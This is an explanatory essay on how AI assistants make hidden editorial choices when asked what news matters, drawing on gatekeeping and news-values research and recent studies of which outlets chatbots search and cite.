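# Hidden editorial judgment when AI assistants decide what news matters

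## What it means to ask an assistant what news matters

AI assistants, or chatbots, are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language. Most can now search the web, and some people use them to follow the news. A user might ask, "What is the most important news today?" The assistant usually lists a few stories, with a sentence or two on each and links to the outlets that reported them. Because the user has not said what makes one story more important than another, the assistant has to supply a standard, although its list reads like a statement of fact.

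Suppose that on one day an earthquake kills 400 people in a distant country, the central bank in the user's own country raises interest rates, a minister there resigns, and a trial finds that a new malaria vaccine works much better than the old ones. Which event is most important depends on whose interests count. For a user with a mortgage it is probably the rate rise, for the user's country perhaps the resignation, and for people in general the earthquake or the vaccine. It also depends on the period. The earthquake outweighs the vaccine if only today's deaths count, but over twenty years the vaccine may well outweigh everything else. Even "today" is ambiguous, because a war in its third year may have produced nothing new since midnight and still matter more than anything that began this morning. The ranking also depends on whether the assistant measures importance by deaths, money, the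 number of people affected, the likely political consequences, or how many outlets ran the story. Finally, the assistant must decide how many items to give. If it gives three, it leaves out one of the four events, and the user has no way of knowing that the event was a candidate.

A *salience question* asks what is important or deserves attention without saying by what standard. Such questions are typically *underdetermined*, meaning that several incompatible answers are defensible because neither the facts nor the wording decides between them. Some answers are still better than others. A list that opened with a celebrity's haircut on the day of a major earthquake would be a bad one by nearly any standard, and a large war would come first by nearly any standard on the day it broke out. Defensible answers differ mostly in the items lower down the list, and on ordinary days. A user can remove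 much of this disagreement by naming a standard. For example, anyone can check the answer to "Which event reported today killed the most people?"

### Accuracy and selection

"Why did the minister resign?" is a factual question about the news. People may dispute the answer, and an assistant that summarizes the dispute still has to choose whose account to put first. But the answer can be checked against a record, and accuracy is the main test.

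Researchers know how to run that test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions to six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each question came from a BBC News article of the same day and asked for one detail, such as the city that would host a round of peace talks, with five options to pick from. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right. (That is an upper bound: without options to choose from, the best systems lost 11% to 13%.)

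Each day the researchers took the top fifteen articles from each of six regional BBC services. The BBC had therefore already decided which events were worth reporting, and the chatbots only had to get the details right. Nobody could write the same kind of answer key for a salience question such as "What is the most important news today?" The BBC's running order could serve as one, but then a high score would mean agreement with the BBC.

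So every line of an answer can be accurate while the choice of stories is open to dispute. On the invented day, one assistant might list the rate rise, the resignation and the vaccine, and another might list the earthquake, the vaccine and the rate rise. A fact-checker would find no errors in either list, but a user who saw only the first would not learn that 400 people had died.

*Editorial judgment* is the choice of which events to report, in what order and at what length. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025), a case study of how language models can help reporters, describes the reporter's part in this as dividing limited time and attention among far too many possible stories. It suggests that a model could make the first round of these judgments in a newsroom. An assistant that tells a user what news matters also makes the final round, since no editor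 sees the list before the user does.

*Gatekeeping* is the wider process by which some items reach an audience and others drop out. In a classic 1950 study, David Manning White examined how a newspaper editor in the American Midwest chose among the stories that news agencies sent in. In one week the editor rejected about nine-tenths of them, kept the rejected copy, and noted the reasons for each rejection as far as memory allowed. *News values* are the criteria that make an event more likely to get through, and they have their own research literature. *Agenda-setting* is the influence of coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues.

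### From question to answer

A language model learns from text that stops before its release, so it cannot know today's events without *retrieval*, which means searching the web and reading pages before it answers. For a salience question, the user names no subject, so the assistant must choose its own search terms. It then reads all or part of the pages returned, picks stories from them, and words the answer, perhaps giving one story a paragraph and another half a line. Each of these steps involves selection. If the search returns nothing about an earthquake, for example, the model cannot rank it. Tests by Suzgun and colleagues suggest how much the answer depends on the search, at least for factual questions. Accuracy was between 51% and 61% with search off and between 89% and 97% with it on, and retrieval failures accounted for more than 70% of all errors. When a model found the right article,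 it nearly always drew the right answer from it.

### In what sense the judgment is hidden

This editorial judgment is hidden, though not necessarily on purpose, because the assistant seldom states the standard of importance it used. The user also does not see the stories it passed over, whereas White could read the editor's rejected copy and his notes on it. And no named editor answers for the choice. A company built the assistant, but usually nobody there picked today's stories or looked at them before they went out.

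Much of this is true of a newspaper's front page too. Editors rarely print their reasons for leading with one story over another, and papers do not publish lists of what they left out. The main difference is that readers can attribute a front page's choices to somebody, though they may be wrong about any particular story. The page carries the name of a paper with an editor and an owner, and readers have opinions about who influences the news. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which summarizes a yearly survey from a journalism research centre in Oxford, includes a question on this from 26 markets. People most often thought that politicians and government officials influence the news, and they also saw considerable influence from media owners. In the United States and Australia, they put owners ahead of every other group.

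A front page is also the same for everyone who buys that edition, so a critic or rival can compare its lead stories with those in the morning's other papers. An assistant's answer goes to one person, and it may change with the wording of the question, the time it is asked, and whatever the assistant has stored about the user. Switching to another assistant also changes the answer. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots relied on materially different pools of sources for the same events, a difference they describe as "invisible to the user".

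An assistant does have some advantages over a newspaper. It can draw on many outlets and usually links to them, while someone who reads a single paper sees only that paper's selection. The user can also ask "Why these stories?" and get an immediate reply. But the reply gives a *stated criterion*, the standard of importance the assistant says it used, which may differ from the standard that shaped the list.

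### How many people get their news this way

For most people, chatbots are still a minor source of news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same Digital News Report, 10% of about 97,500 respondents in 48 markets use them for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use ranges from 4% in the United Kingdom to 14% in South Korea, and from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. Chatbot news users are also more likely to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents. Most current users therefore probably see news selected by other people as well as by the assistant, which limits the effect of any one hidden choice for now.

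Only some of this use involves asking what news matters. Across 45 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions about a story, and 35% get the latest news. Getting the latest news is the closest of these uses to asking "What is the most important news today?", though it must also include requests for the latest on a subject the user has already chosen. Since 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, about 3% or 4% of all respondents use them to get the latest news, and the share who ask an open question about importance is presumably smaller. In Taiwan and South Korea, however, where many people are used to news aggregators, getting the news is the most common use.

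Surveys differ on whether the use of AI for news is growing in the United States. The Reuters Institute found no growth in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany. Haner (2026), of the Pew Research Center, reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Pew's survey came about half a year later and did not ask about weekly use, so both results can be right. The figure was lower in a Gallup poll from May that used stricter wording. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that 7% of US adults in that poll said they rely on AI for news and information a great deal or a fair amount.

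Far more people see AI answers without going to a chatbot, because search engines now put them above the links. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is a separate survey of nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. Simon (2026), a co-author, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 57% of respondents had seen or used an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine in the past week. In the United States, Eddy (2026) found in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 59% of adults come across them often or extremely often, up from 45% a year before. These figures do not measure how many people see AI-selected news. The Reuters Institute points out that Google disables its AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly on breaking or developing stories, and shows a row of articles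 from news outlets instead. The summaries do appear for background questions about events in the news.

Chatbot users trust news from AI chatbots far more than non-users do. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trust it, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public as a whole. Simon reports that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers. The two surveys covered different countries and framed the matter differently, so little can be concluded from the gap between 44% and 72%. Neither figure separates trust in the facts from trust in the choice of stories, and a person could reasonably trust the facts without having thought about the choice. Convenience also attracts more people than trust does. In the nine-country survey, 64% gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other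 sources. People who use an assistant for speed have little reason to ask how it chose the stories.

Users could still follow the links. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, according to the Reuters Institute, about the same as for search (44%) and more than for social media (36%). The survey's much lower figure of 4% is a share of all respondents, most of whom do not use chatbots for news. Both figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* highlights two reasons for clicking that the survey found to be more common among chatbot users than among users of search or social media: 44% want to verify the facts and 43% want to check the source. Both are checks on accuracy. A user who opens every link on a list of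 five stories can establish whether those five are true, but none of the links leads to a story that the assistant left out.

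## The criteria editors use, and why they yield no single ranking

Editors were choosing the day's most important stories long before AI assistants were, and researchers have studied their criteria for about 75 years. Most researchers could examine only the stories newspapers published, but in 1950 David Manning White also had the stories an editor had rejected.

### One editor's reasons

The editor White called "Mr. Gates" had about 25 years' experience and chose the national and international news for a morning paper. In about a third of his rejections he thought the story was not worth running, and his notes included "too Red" and "don't care for suicides". He rejected most of the others because he had no room or had already picked another report of the same event. In *The gatekeeper* (1964 reprint), White called the selection "highly subjective" and traced it to the editor's own experiences,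 attitudes and expectations.

Lack of space does not explain why an editor dropped one story rather than another, so the notes do not show which criterion the editor used for most of the rejections.

Choices that look personal in one editor's notes can look almost mechanical when many papers are compared. Whitney and Becker (1982) describe Gold and Simmons's study of 24 Iowa dailies that took all their state, national and international news from a single Associated Press wire. Gold and Simmons ranked subjects by their share of the wire and by their share of each paper. Agreement between the rankings was 0.915, where 1 means identical. So if the wire carried more crime than farming, the papers generally did too. This is compatible with White's result, since an editor can keep the agency's proportions and still choose among the crime stories on personal grounds. But it suggests that whoever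 supplies the stories makes many of the choices before the editor sees them.

Employers also influence editors' choices. *The roots of a sociology of news* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses White's article alongside Warren Breed's 1955 study of how news organizations teach reporters to follow policy. Some of what White attributed to one man's attitudes may therefore have come from the newsroom.

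After White, Gieber (1956) studied 16 telegraph editors, who picked stories from the agency wires. Gieber wrote that such an editor ideally selects items appropriate to the readers' "needs". Few editors would object to this ideal, but two who accept it can still choose different stories because it does not rank readers' many needs.

### Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors

Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, looked for patterns in news selection that hold whoever the editor is. They were peace researchers in Oslo who worried that governments and citizens act on the picture of the world that the news gives them. They compared world events to radio stations all broadcasting at once, and asked which signals a person turning the dial would notice. This comparison gave them eight factors, and they added four more that they thought applied at least in "the northwestern corner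 of the world".

| Factor | An event is more likely to become news if... |
|---|---|
| Frequency | it unfolds between one issue of the paper and the next, as a murder does |
| Threshold | it is big or intense enough |
| Unambiguity | its meaning is clear |
| Meaningfulness | it happens in a similar culture, or has consequences for the reader |
| Consonance | it fits what people expect or want |
| Unexpectedness | it is rare or unpredicted, among events that are meaningful and consonant |
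| Continuity | it is already in the news |
| Composition | it balances the other items on the page |
| Elite nations | it involves a powerful country |
| Elite people | it involves powerful or famous people |
| Persons | a journalist can present it as the act of particular people |
| Negativity | its consequences are bad |

Galtung and Ruge then treated each factor as present or absent, so an event scores between 0 and 12. Their *additivity hypothesis* is that a higher score makes an event more likely to become news. Their *complementarity hypothesis* is that an event low on one factor must be high on another to become news. For example, an ordinary person in a distant country gets into the paper only if something dramatic or terrible happens, whereas a king's birthday is news without any disaster. Each of the 66 possible pairs of factors gives a prediction of this kind.

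If an event needs a score of 6 to become news, it can reach that score through 924 different combinations of six factors. Galtung and Ruge suggested that the public may not notice the factors because the combinations vary so much. They also expected journalists to exaggerate whatever made a story newsworthy. They thought both selection and exaggeration would recur at each step between the event and the reader.

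They tested some of this on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers, covering the Congo and Cuba crises of July 1960 and the Cyprus crisis of March and early April 1964. Four foreign news agencies supplied about 87% of the material, so the study was mostly about international news published in Norwegian.

Galtung and Ruge predicted that news about lower-ranked people would be more negative. On a scale from −1 (all negative) to +1 (all positive), coverage in the Cyprus cuttings scored +0.39 for British top leaders, −0.20 for other elite Britons and −0.33 for ordinary Britons. Across nine national groups, 23 of 27 such comparisons matched the prediction. The results were unclear for a second prediction, that more distant nations would get more negative coverage.

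The *Journal of Peace Research*, which had published the theory, later ran a critique, *International News*, which objects that most attempts to test additivity and complementarity neglect data from outside the media. The objection is serious. Ordinary people may appear in worse news because editors demand it or because worse things happen to them. Only a list of events compiled independently of the press, including those no paper reported, could separate the two explanations. The critique adds that the theory as a whole may be impossible to disprove. Galtung and Ruge had warned that they had hypothesized the factors, not demonstrated them.

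Even if the theory is entirely right, it does not rank unlike events. By the threshold factor, a bigger dam gets more coverage when it opens, and a more violent murder gets bigger headlines. Galtung and Ruge point out that this does not settle "what has greater amplitude, the dam or the murder". Their 0-to-12 score does compare the two, but only because it counts all twelve factors equally, and they did not show that editors do that. The score also produces many ties.

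### Harcup and O'Neill's revisions

Galtung and Ruge started with a theory of how events become news, while Harcup and O'Neill (2001), in *What Is News?*, started with published stories. Harcup and O'Neill, who had both worked as journalists, wanted to know whether Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors, which were based on three foreign crises, also fitted everyday news. They looked for the factors in 1,276 stories from *The Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Daily Telegraph* in March 1999, each the most prominent on its page.

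The factors appeared often enough, led by unambiguity (589 stories) and elite people (588), but they were hard to apply. Harcup and O'Neill could not say whether 20 deaths in ten road accidents are bigger news than five deaths in one rail crash. The "elite people" category covered both the Spice Girls and the President of the United States. Threshold, the factor closest to what most people would call importance, appeared in only 173 stories, and the researchers often wondered why a story was in the paper at all.

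Their replacement list had ten values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-up and the newspaper's own agenda. The agenda included such things as the paper's campaigns and its owner's commercial interests. The new list dropped frequency and unambiguity, and separated the powerful from the famous. A story generally had to satisfy one or more of the ten values.

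Fifteen years later they tested their own list. Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, coded 711 lead stories from ten British papers, one week of each, spread across November 2014. They also coded 25 of the year's most widely shared stories from British news sites, ten from Facebook and fifteen from Twitter. Most stories satisfied several values at once:

| News value | Newspaper leads (711) | Shared stories (25) |
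|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 62% | 56% |
| Surprise | 49% | 64% |
| Entertainment | 47% | 68% |
| Follow-up | 31% | 36% |
| Power elite | 30% | 12% |
| Relevance | 29% | 32% |
| Magnitude | 23% | 28% |
| Celebrity | 20% | 20% |
| Good news | 19% | 20% |
| Organization's own agenda | 7% | 8% |

Twenty-five stories are too few for the smaller differences to mean much. The gap for the power elite is more meaningful. The most popular item on Facebook was a set of pictures of icicles, and none of the ten Facebook stories was about powerful people or institutions.

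Harcup and O'Neill then expanded the list to fifteen by adding conflict, drama, exclusivity, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability", meaning that journalists expect people to pass the story on. Exclusivity and shareability have little to do with how much an event matters. For example, the same flood is an exclusive for the paper that reports it first but not for a rival that reports it later.

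Papers also use the list very differently, so two that recognize the same fifteen values can still produce front pages with hardly a story in common. Magnitude, which covers stories with many people involved, large potential impact or extreme events, appeared in 26 of the *Telegraph*'s 63 leads and in 1 of *The Sun*'s 66. The weeks were not the same for every paper, and the coding involved judgment, but neither seems likely to explain a gap that wide.

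### Published news and important news

Harcup and O'Neill also acknowledge in both studies that when published stories are coded, a value found in a story may have come from the writing rather than the event. Unambiguity ranked first in 1999, but reporters learn to open with one clear point, and that month they wrote clear stories even about NATO's bombing of Serbia, which was far from clear. Whether something counts as "bad news" can also depend on the paper. The *Daily Mail* presented the new minimum wage as bad for both employers and employees, when it could as easily have called it good news for either.

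*Delving into the Discourse* (Bednarek and Caple, 2017) cites a common definition of news value analysis as the search for a "property of an event" that makes it more likely to become news. A property that appears only once a reporter has written the story cannot explain why an editor sent the reporter. Some properties, such as an earthquake's death toll, do belong to the event, though whether the toll appears in the first paragraph depends on who writes the story.

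Lists of news values also describe what editors publish, which may differ from what they should publish. In *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later*, Galtung (2020) recalls starting with two separate problems. The first was how events become news, and the second, "more normative" problem was why journalists prefer bad news and whether anything is wrong with that. He and Ruge had already partly answered the second in 1965, when they recommended that journalists "try and counteract all twelve factors", with more coverage of slow developments, ordinary people, distant countries and things that go well. A language model prompted to rank stories by their list would therefore be copying habits that Galtung and Ruge wanted journalists to break.

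In Harcup and O'Neill's summary, Stuart Hall went further and argued that news values look like neutral routine but carry an ideology, a way of seeing the world that comes to seem natural. Even someone who rejects Hall's Marxism can accept the weaker claim that preferring stories about powerful countries is a choice with political effects, whether or not the editor thinks of it as political.

According to Harcup and O'Neill's review, the sociologist Herbert Gans found that US journalists treated some domestic stories as important and others as merely interesting. A story was important if it involved people of high rank, affected the nation, affected large numbers of people, or had significance for the past and future. Role reversals and hero stories were interesting. A user who asks for the most important news presumably wants the first kind, which rules out much of Harcup and O'Neill's list,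 including entertainment and shareability. The remaining criteria can still conflict, because an event may affect very large numbers of people but not the user's nation.

### Priorities inferred from homepages

Researchers can also study layout instead of editors' reasons. In *NewsHomepages*, Welsh, Kaz and colleagues (2025) rely on the convention that editors give more important stories more space and place them nearer the top left. They collected 363,340 snapshots of 3,489 news homepages between 2019 and 2024.

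The researchers used these to model individual outlets' preferences. Software first found each story's box on the page. The researchers then compared neighbouring stories in pairs, because a story's place depends on what else happened that day, and recorded which had the larger area or the better position. They trained a small language model for each of 31 outlets to predict the preferred story from its text, with dates and reporters' names removed.

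For *The New York Times*, the best model had an F1 score of 93 out of 100 at predicting which of two stories was larger on the homepage, and 75 when the target combined size and position. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) The models did worse on other outlets, getting between 57% and 82% of pairs right in a sample of thirteen. Layout therefore follows learnable patterns, though some of them may not concern importance. The models read each story's text as it appeared on the homepage, where prominent stories often get a summary as well as a headline, so they may have predicted some of the results from length alone.

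Welsh and colleagues then measured how far outlets agree. For nine outlets from across the political range, they had each outlet's model rank the same sets of 1,000 articles. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of article pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. *Breitbart*, on the right, and *Mother Jones*, on the left, had one of the highest rates of agreement, even though they cover different subjects.

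This is weak evidence that editors agree. *Breitbart*'s model was among the worst, with an F1 of 23, so its ordering may poorly reflect how *Breitbart*'s editors rank stories. Nobody asked editors at the two outlets to rank the same list, and Welsh and colleagues say that without such a "gold truth" they cannot fully check their results. They tested only US-based sites.

In another test, models of seven outlets ranked the same list of policies from San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The top ten from *The Weather Channel*'s model included a measure to reduce pollution from wastewater. *The Wall Street Journal*'s favoured bond sales and contract changes, and *Mother Jones*'s included protection for the city's sanctuary status. The rankings differed because the models had learned different preferences.

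### Four stories and three weightings

The table uses invented scores to show which parts of a ranking depend on which criterion has the most weight and which do not. It scores a foreign earthquake, a national budget, a vaccine result and a celebrity quarrel from 0 to 10 on present harm, relevance to the reader and long-run effect. Each story's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. If harm has a weight of 0.6 and the other criteria have 0.2 each, the earthquake gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.8. The last three columns show the totals when each criterion in turn has the 0.6 weight.

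| Story | Harm | Relevance | Long run | Total, harm at 0.6 | Total, relevance at 0.6 | Total, long run at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign earthquake | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| National budget | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Vaccine result | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The earthquake, the budget and the vaccine each come first under one set of weights, though the scores are the same each time and the arithmetic is correct. A better search, a more careful fact-check or a more capable model would not settle the order, because the weights are not facts about the four events.

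Even if all criteria get equal weight, the ranking depends on how finely they are divided, and no division is neutral. With three criteria, the budget comes first with an average of 5.7, against 4.7 for the vaccine and 4.3 for the earthquake. If somebody splits present harm into deaths and damage, and gives each story its old harm score on both, the earthquake comes first with 5.25, against 5.0 for the budget. Weighting Galtung and Ruge's twelve factors equally raises the same problem, since two of them are about elites.

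The quarrel ranks last under all three weightings in the table because it scores lower than each of the other stories on every criterion. It would also rank last under any other weighting, as long as no weight is negative and they are not all zero. Of the 24 possible orders of the four stories, 18 put a different story last, and no such weighting produces any of them. Some weighting produces each of the other six.

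The same reasoning applies to rules without weights, such as "put the deadliest event first, and use relevance to break ties". Under any sensible rule, a story that beats another on every criterion should rank above it. Sometimes this also determines which story comes first, as when a new war scores highest on all three criteria.

These three criteria therefore rule out some answers to what news matters most, but they don't determine a single one. Ranking the quarrel above the earthquake by these criteria would be wrong, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the budget belongs above the earthquake.

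The quarrel loses only because of the criteria in the table. If entertainment were added and given most of the weight, the quarrel could lead, as it might in a tabloid. The argument therefore needs some limit on what counts as a criterion of importance. The wording of the question supplies part of that limit, since it asks what is important, not what is entertaining, and few people would call a quarrel more important than an earthquake because it is more fun to read about. But the limit is vague. People can reasonably dispute whether the table should include an event's effect on national pride or the attention it is already getting.

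### What the user could settle

Some of the uncertainty comes only from missing information about the user. Suppose the user lives in the country where the earthquake struck. The earthquake's relevance might rise from 2 to 9, and the budget, now a foreign one, might fall from 9 to 2. The earthquake then leads whether harm or relevance has the most weight, which leaves the budget out of the three candidates for first place. The vaccine still leads, by 6.4 to 5.2, when long-run effect has the most weight.

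The choice of stories also depends on the period covered. A user who has been away for a month needs a different list from one who read the news last night. Galtung and Ruge noticed that a daily misses slow developments that a weekly or a yearbook may pick up. An assistant has no fixed publication schedule, so either the user gives a period or the assistant assumes one.

Other disagreements would remain however much the assistant knew about its users' jobs, mortgages or travel plans. Two users in the same country could ask about the same day, accept every score in the table, and still disagree about which story should lead. One might choose the earthquake because she thinks a death abroad matters as much as a death at home. The other might choose the budget because he thinks people owe more to their fellow citizens. They might also disagree about how much a benefit twenty years away should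 count against a loss today.

This is also different from a dispute about the scores. Later trials could in principle settle a disagreement between the two users about whether the vaccine deserves its 9 for long-run effect, but they couldn't show how much weight long-run effect should get.

If one user says how to weigh the criteria, for instance by asking what matters most "for my household", that user has made the value judgment, though the other may still disagree with it. If neither does, an assistant that knows the country and the period still has to rank the earthquake above or below the vaccine, whether or not it tells the user that the order depends on values.

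## What the assistant searches for and which outlets it reads

What an assistant finds depends on the queries it writes, the search engine it uses, and which publishers let it read their pages.

### From the question to the citations

In a 2024 Reuters Institute study, Fletcher, Adami and Nielsen ran what they believed was the first systematic test of how chatbots respond to requests for the latest news. They gave ChatGPT and Bard (now Gemini) the address of a news site and asked for its five top headlines. The chatbots had little to decide, because the user had chosen the outlet and the outlet's editors had ranked the stories. When a user asks a current assistant "What is the most important news today?", the assistant has to choose both the outlets and the stories.

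The assistant starts by writing search queries, which Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, call its "first editorial decision". Suppose again that a trial of a new malaria vaccine is among the day's events. A query such as "top news today" would probably return front pages and live blogs. These would mention the vaccine only if their editors had chosen to include it, so the assistant would adopt those editors' news values along with their stories. Queries by subject, such as "politics news" and "business news", would return more detail, but the assistant would be choosing which subjects count before it had seen any stories. If no query covered health or science, it would probably miss the vaccine. It couldn't search for the trial by name, because it wouldn't know that the results were out.

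A search engine then returns a ranked list, which may be short. Klonick and DiResta (2026) recount in *Invisible Source Skew* that in September 2025 Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 results at once, which left companies that supply search data with only the top 10 or 20. A vaccine report ranked 25th would then be dropped before any model judged it. The list can also include outdated pages that look current. When Klonick and DiResta wrote in August, Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, had apparently not updated any article since April 24. An independent analysis had counted roughly 356,000 citations of it across AI systems.

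Next, the assistant opens some of the pages. A subscription site may show it only the first few lines, and a site that blocks it shows nothing. The assistant writes its answer from the pages it has read and usually links to only a few of them.

Researchers outside the AI companies can often see only these final links. If none of the links covers the vaccine, they cannot tell whether the assistant never searched for it, the search engine ranked it too low, or the model read about it and left it out. Most of the studies below count citations, so they show which outlets an assistant cited but give only indirect evidence of the stage at which others were excluded.

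### What five models looked up before the Senate elections

Miyazaki and Thompson recorded the queries as well. Their study, for the newsletter Free Systems, covered the 35 US Senate races of November 2026. Every day from October 17 to November 3, they asked five models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same question about each race. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five for each combination of model, race and day. A voter might plausibly ask the question, which named the race but left the model to decide whether to cover how to vote, the candidates' positions or the polls.

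Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and mostly searched for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including the candidates, the main issues and how to vote. A voter who used Claude would therefore probably have read more about who was ahead, and one who used GPT more about what the candidates proposed. This isn't certain, because a model could describe a long-serving senator's positions from its training without searching, though it would have learned much less about a newcomer to politics.

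The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations were to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. Each mix of sources reflects the priorities of the people who wrote them. A campaign site covers the issues the candidate wants to talk about, whereas a news report covers what a journalist thought worth reporting, perhaps including a scandal that the campaign site leaves out. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as elections, more often than any site that averages polls.

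The news outlet used most was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini, and *The New York Times* for Grok. When two models got the same question on the same day, most pairs had less than 10% of their sources in common. For example, two answers that cite six sources each and share one have one source in common out of eleven, or 9%.

The answers may have differed less than the low overlap in their sources suggests. The Associated Press is a news agency that sells its reports to other outlets, and Yahoo republishes many other outlets' articles, so a GPT answer that cites the first and a Claude answer that cites the second could draw on the same article. The Iowa dailies that took all their outside news from one Associated Press wire had different editors but still ended up with much the same mix of subjects. Researchers would have to compare the events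 and facts in the answers to find out whether something similar happens with assistants. Some of the difference may also be chance, since a model that gets the same question twice may not find the same pages.

### Three models against Google News

The Senate study compared models with each other. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025, revised 2026), Minici, Consonni and colleagues compared three models with Google News, which lists articles from many outlets. Every evening for seven days in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise. That made 168 requests to each system and at most 1,680 links from each.

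| System | Links returned | Different outlets overall | Average outlets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

Minici and colleagues conclude that the models expose users to a narrower pool of outlets than Google News does. The evidence is clearest for GPT-4o-Mini, which returned almost as many links as Google News but took them from fewer than half as many outlets. Gemini gave only about five links per answer when the researchers had asked for ten, so some of its shortfall must come from having fewer chances to include a new outlet. Gemini's average number of outlets per topic was not significantly lower than that of Google News. Claude's average was significantly lower, but Claude also gave fewer links than the researchers asked for.

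The researchers measured how evenly each system spread its links among outlets with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 if every outlet gets the same number of links, and it approaches 1 if one outlet out of many gets nearly all of them. For example, if ten links go to four outlets and one gets seven, the index is 0.45. Google News spread its links most evenly and GPT-4o-Mini least evenly, with Claude and Gemini in between. The totals in the table fit this ranking, since GPT-4o-Mini linked to each of its outlets 13 times on average and Google News about 6 times. The index does not measure how many outlets a system uses, so a system that always linked to the same two outlets equally often would score 0.

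Minici and colleagues measured political leaning and reliability using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a media watchdog that sorts outlets into seven groups from far left to extreme right and scores them for factual accuracy. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o-Mini gave more space to right-leaning outlets and to more factual ones. Claude leaned slightly further right than Google News and favoured the websites of institutions and civil-society groups. Gemini leaned modestly to the left, with no significant difference in factual accuracy. A second measure of reliability, which Wikipedia's editors maintain, gave similar results.

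These leanings are relative to Google News, and Minici and colleagues cite earlier research that found Google leans left. A model somewhat to the right of Google News could therefore be close to the centre.

The study opens with the example of a user asking "What's in the news today?", but the researchers chose the topics themselves, about half of them from a published list of controversial issues. The results therefore show which outlets the models used for a given topic, but not whether a model would have looked up sea-level rise without a prompt to do so. The companies have since replaced all three models, so the particular leanings may no longer hold. However, the Senate study replicated the broader finding, that systems given the same request rely on different outlets, with models from late 2026.

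### English pages for Hindi questions

The language of the question affects what an assistant finds. Suzgun and colleagues asked each of their questions in the language of the BBC article behind it, and all six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy compared with 89% to 91% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi and reasoned competently in it, so the researchers attribute the gap to retrieval. When the chatbots answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

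One question was about the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur, India, which a local newspaper would report but an English-language encyclopedia probably would not. Even English-language reports often gave different details from the Hindi article on the same event, so a model could read a good report and still get the answer wrong.

An open-ended question would probably make this worse. A factual question in Hindi at least identifies the event to look for. If somebody in Kanpur asks in Hindi for the most important news and the assistant reads mainly English pages, it will choose among the events that English-language editors thought worth covering. This is a guess, because Suzgun and colleagues asked only factual questions. Their results also suggest that the effect would vary by language, since models answered Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions about as well as English ones.

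The BBC is an unusually easy source for an assistant to find. Suzgun and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower for outlets that search engines index less thoroughly, which presumably include much of the world's local press.

### Publishers that keep assistants out

Some publishers don't want assistants to read their pages. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its content, but a test by the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, suggests the results have been uneven. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that Google's AI Overviews drew on the BBC in 52.5% of answers to news queries, and the AI search engine Perplexity did so in 36%. *ChatGPT's top news sources revealed*, an article about the same test, reports that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, so users can't infer which outlets an assistant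 can read from the company that built it.

ChatGPT never used the BBC, but it drew on GB News, a much smaller broadcaster with a right-wing outlook, in 3% of its answers. Few British editors would have planned a news service that way. It probably happened because the BBC objected and GB News did not, or objected less effectively.

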